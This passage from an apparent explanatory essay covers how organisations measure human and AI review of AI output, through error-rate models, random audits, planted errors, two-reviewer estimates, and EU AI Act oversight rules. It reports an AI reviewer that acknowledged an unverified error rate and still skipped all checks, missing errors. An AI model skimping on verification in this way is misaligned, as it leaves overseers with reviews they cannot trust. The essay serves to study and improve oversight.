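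Organisations can therefore ask for approval less often and make each request easier to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends making it clearer whether an action can be undone. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired of being asked.

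### How much checking the error rate justifies

Once an output reaches a reviewer, the right amount of checking depends on how often the AI is wrong. Lijo's search model makes four predictions about this:

- Each tenfold fall in the error rate reduces checking time by the same amount. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, the reduction is about 11.5 minutes.
- A more accurate AI saves reviewers time but doesn't reduce escaped errors until it is good enough to use unchecked. In Lijo's example, about 0.85% of outputs go out with an error whether the AI was wrong 30% of the time or 2%.
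- Making output easier to check reduces both escaped errors and total time.
- Reviewers who think the AI is more reliable than it is finish sooner and miss more errors.

Lijo tested the first and last predictions on the AI reviewer mentioned earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer could look up each of a brief's nine figures in the companies' accounts. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error it missed as 10 hours. With these values, checking all nine figures is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

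The reviewer checked more when Lijo told it that errors were more common, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either every figure or none. It looked up no figures in about three quarters of reviews when the error rate was 2%, and every figure in every review when the rate was 10% or more.

The last prediction also held, as the AI reviewer missed more errors when Lijo understated how common they were. It corrected the brief every time it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, so all 16 missed errors came from reviews in which it hadn't looked up such a line. Adding an instruction to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

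People may differ from this reviewer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, even people who opened a source accepted most of the wrong answers. Getting human reviewers to look at the evidence may therefore not be enough. They also need a realistic idea of the error rate, which someone has to measure.

### Random deep checks

The most direct method is to choose some approved outputs at random and check them thoroughly. The invented reviewer described earlier catches 40 errors and approves 915 outputs. If an auditor checks 100 of those 915 and finds 7 errors, about 64 errors probably escaped in total. The estimated catch rate is then 40/(40 + 64), or 38%. Because the auditor checked only 100 outputs, the 95% interval is wide, from about 24% to 56%.

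The auditor must not choose outputs because they look doubtful, since this would leave out the convincing errors that reviewers are most likely to miss. Jarmak recommends also sampling cases that an automatic filter passed, including the kinds it is likely to get wrong. If the auditor deliberately checks more of the difficult cases, the calculation has to adjust for their share of the real workload.

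Random checks can also show when review is no longer worthwhile. If an auditor checks k outputs and finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/k. In Lijo's example, checking isn't worthwhile once the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, and it takes 352 audits with no errors to show that the AI has reached that level. The result applies only to the type of task that the auditor checked, and a new version of the AI would need new audits. Auditors also miss errors, which makes both the AI and the reviewers look better than they are.

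### Planted errors

When errors are rare, reviewers doing a random audit spend most of their time on correct work. An organisation can learn more from each review by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors. Suppose an editor puts 50 wrong figures into a batch of AI-drafted reports and keeps a list of them. Reviewers find 30, so their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. Planting 200 errors instead of 50 would roughly halve the interval's width.

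The reviewers also find 12 real errors. If they catch real errors as often as planted ones, the batch originally contained about

12 / 0.60 = 20 real errors,

of which eight remain. The interval for the catch rate gives a range of 17 to 26 real errors. But chance also affects how many of the real errors reviewers happen to find, and allowing for this widens the range to roughly 13 to 31.

The bigger risk is that planted errors are easier to find than real ones. If reviewers in this example catch only 40% of real errors, the batch contained 30 and 18 remain, not eight. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) measured this kind of bias by having 12 AI models review hardware designs. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, whereas the real bugs were part of code that an AI had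 generated to look right. An organisation could therefore base its planted errors on mistakes its AI has made.

Reviewers should also have to say what is wrong. One of Mahmud's models, Llama 3.3, flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. The test also needs some correct work, because a reviewer who rejects nearly everything would find nearly all the planted errors. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test with both. The AI reviewer the developers chose caught 46 of the 47 planted defects that reached it, but it also rejected 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect. Most of those objections did point out real weaknesses.

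Many airports routinely use software that plants images of guns, bombs and other threats in X-rays of real luggage. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little practice or feedback. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that screeners at one European airport spotted 88% of the planted threats.

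Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images and judged about a third unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a gun on top of a small purse, where nobody would try to hide one. Screeners may learn to look for such signs instead of weapons, so we can't infer from the 88% what share of real threats they would find.

Planting errors to measure the quality of review may also improve it, because people tend to miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. If an organisation stopped planting errors, its catch rate might therefore fall below the last measured value.

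Planted errors must not do harm. Anthropic's vendor changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the request never ran the dangerous command. An editor who plants wrong figures in reports has to remove any that reviewers missed before anyone uses the reports.

### Estimating errors from two reviewers

An organisation can also estimate the number of errors without planting any, by having two people review the same work separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found. If the second reviewer catches half of all errors, those 15 errors imply a total of 30:

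(20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

Together the two reviewers found 25 different errors, so about five remain. The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. If both reviewers had found eight of the same errors instead of ten, the estimated total would have been about 38 instead of 30.

The calculation assumes that when one reviewer misses an error, the other is no less likely than usual to find it. But a report might have 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and each reviewer might have an 80% chance of finding each easy error and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer would find 18 errors, and 13 of those would be found by both, so the formula would give a total of about 25. Together they would have found 23, which suggests that only two remain, but there would be 17 left. The estimate would be even further off if there were some errors that neither reviewer could find.

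Reviewers who discuss the work or read the same AI critique also tend to find more of the same errors, which makes the estimate too low. If one reviewer checks the figures and the other checks the reasoning, they may find almost none of the same errors, and the estimate will be far too high. Splitting the work this way can be a good way to catch errors, but it makes this estimate useless.

### What the law requires and what it tests

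The oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act were due to apply from August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the first of these duties will apply from 2 December 2027.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could give reviewers the required powers and information without ever finding out how many errors they miss.

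Critics worry that such rules provide someone to blame without making the system safer. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued that people often can't provide the oversight that policies ask of them, and that the policies then make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and help the agencies and companies behind them avoid responsibility. Naito cites Elish's earlier term for a person who takes the blame in this way, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Most of Anthropic's testers would have been in this position if the commands had been real, because the record would have shown that the testers authorised them.

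The fault may lie in how organisations apply the rules. Article 14 requires that reviewers have real power to intervene, and it mentions automation bias, so a company that gives a reviewer far too many cases may be breaking the rule rather than revealing a flaw in it. Removing the reviewer could also leave nobody with the authority to stop a harmful decision. These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't show that the person catches many errors.

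Others might accept nominal review if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito replies that where errors cause severe harm, their total number matters as well as their rate. If the error rate halves but the volume of work triples, there are 50% more errors.

Green proposes making agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. EU rules on airport security already require something like this for individual reviewers. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that, at many airports, screeners who find too few of the planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they can return to screening.
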